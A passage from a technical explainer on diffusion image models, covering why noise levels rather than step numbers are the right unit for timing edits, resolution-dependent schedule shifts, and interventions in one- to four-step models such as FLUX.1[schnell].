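| 30 | 0.25 | 9 | 0.50 | 1 |

Suppose an edit can move an object until t = 0.6. The run reaches that noise level after 16 steps without the shift and after almost 27 with it. At step 20, the edit therefore fails on the first schedule and works on the second. Two models could differ in this way even if they behave identically at each noise level, so the difference alone doesn't show that they settle layout in different ways.

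Converting step numbers to noise levels solves this problem for images of the same size. When sizes differ, the number of pixels also matters, because averaging over more pixels removes more noise. An image three times as wide and three times as high has nine times as many pixels, so its large shapes are equally visible at one-ninth of the SNR. The shift exactly compensates for that difference, so step 20 of the shifted run on the larger image should show about as much layout as step 20 of the unshifted run on the smaller one.

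Results from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues illustrate why noise levels are a better unit than step numbers. When they halved or doubled the number of steps for EDM2-S, the best guidance interval stayed at the same noise levels, so the same interval given as step numbers would have been wrong in both cases. Using the interval lowered FID by 0.65 in the 16-step runs (to 1.84) and by 0.57 in the 64-step runs (to 1.70).

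### Models that take one to four steps

Some recent models are trained to imitate a long denoising run in a few steps. A one-step model turns pure noise into a finished picture in a single step, so a user can't choose when to intervene, but can still change the prompt, the starting noise or the activations in a chosen layer. Tinaz and colleagues cite earlier work that found highly interpretable features in the activations of SDXL Turbo, a one-step model.

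With four evenly spaced steps on the linear path, the network runs at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With the shift above, it runs at t = 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. The last call in the shifted schedule starts with equal amounts of noise and image and has to finish the picture. It covers the same noise levels as the last quarter of the 40-step run, including most of those at which fine detail emerges. Late changes in style and changes in texture both have to happen in this call, so timing alone can't separate them.

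Advice about layout should be more reliable for few-step models, since their first call still begins from pure noise, when the picture can change the most. This is only an expectation, because these models learn to produce sharp images quickly and may settle layout sooner than an ordinary model does at the same noise level. It would be easy to test on a four-step model, which has only 15 combinations of steps in which to apply an edit. A researcher could try them all and measure layout and texture for each.

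Interventions are still possible in few-step models such as FLUX.1[schnell], a few-step version of FLUX.1. *SHIFT* (2026) steers both this model and the full FLUX.1[dev], mainly to remove unwanted concepts from images. It edits the text representations in selected layers, so the user chooses where to intervene as well as when. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that the inputs to parts of FLUX.1[schnell] shift from one denoising step to the next, so its analysis tool takes the timestep into account. Even in a run of a few steps, a feature found at one step may not do the same thing at the others, so it needs to be checked there too.
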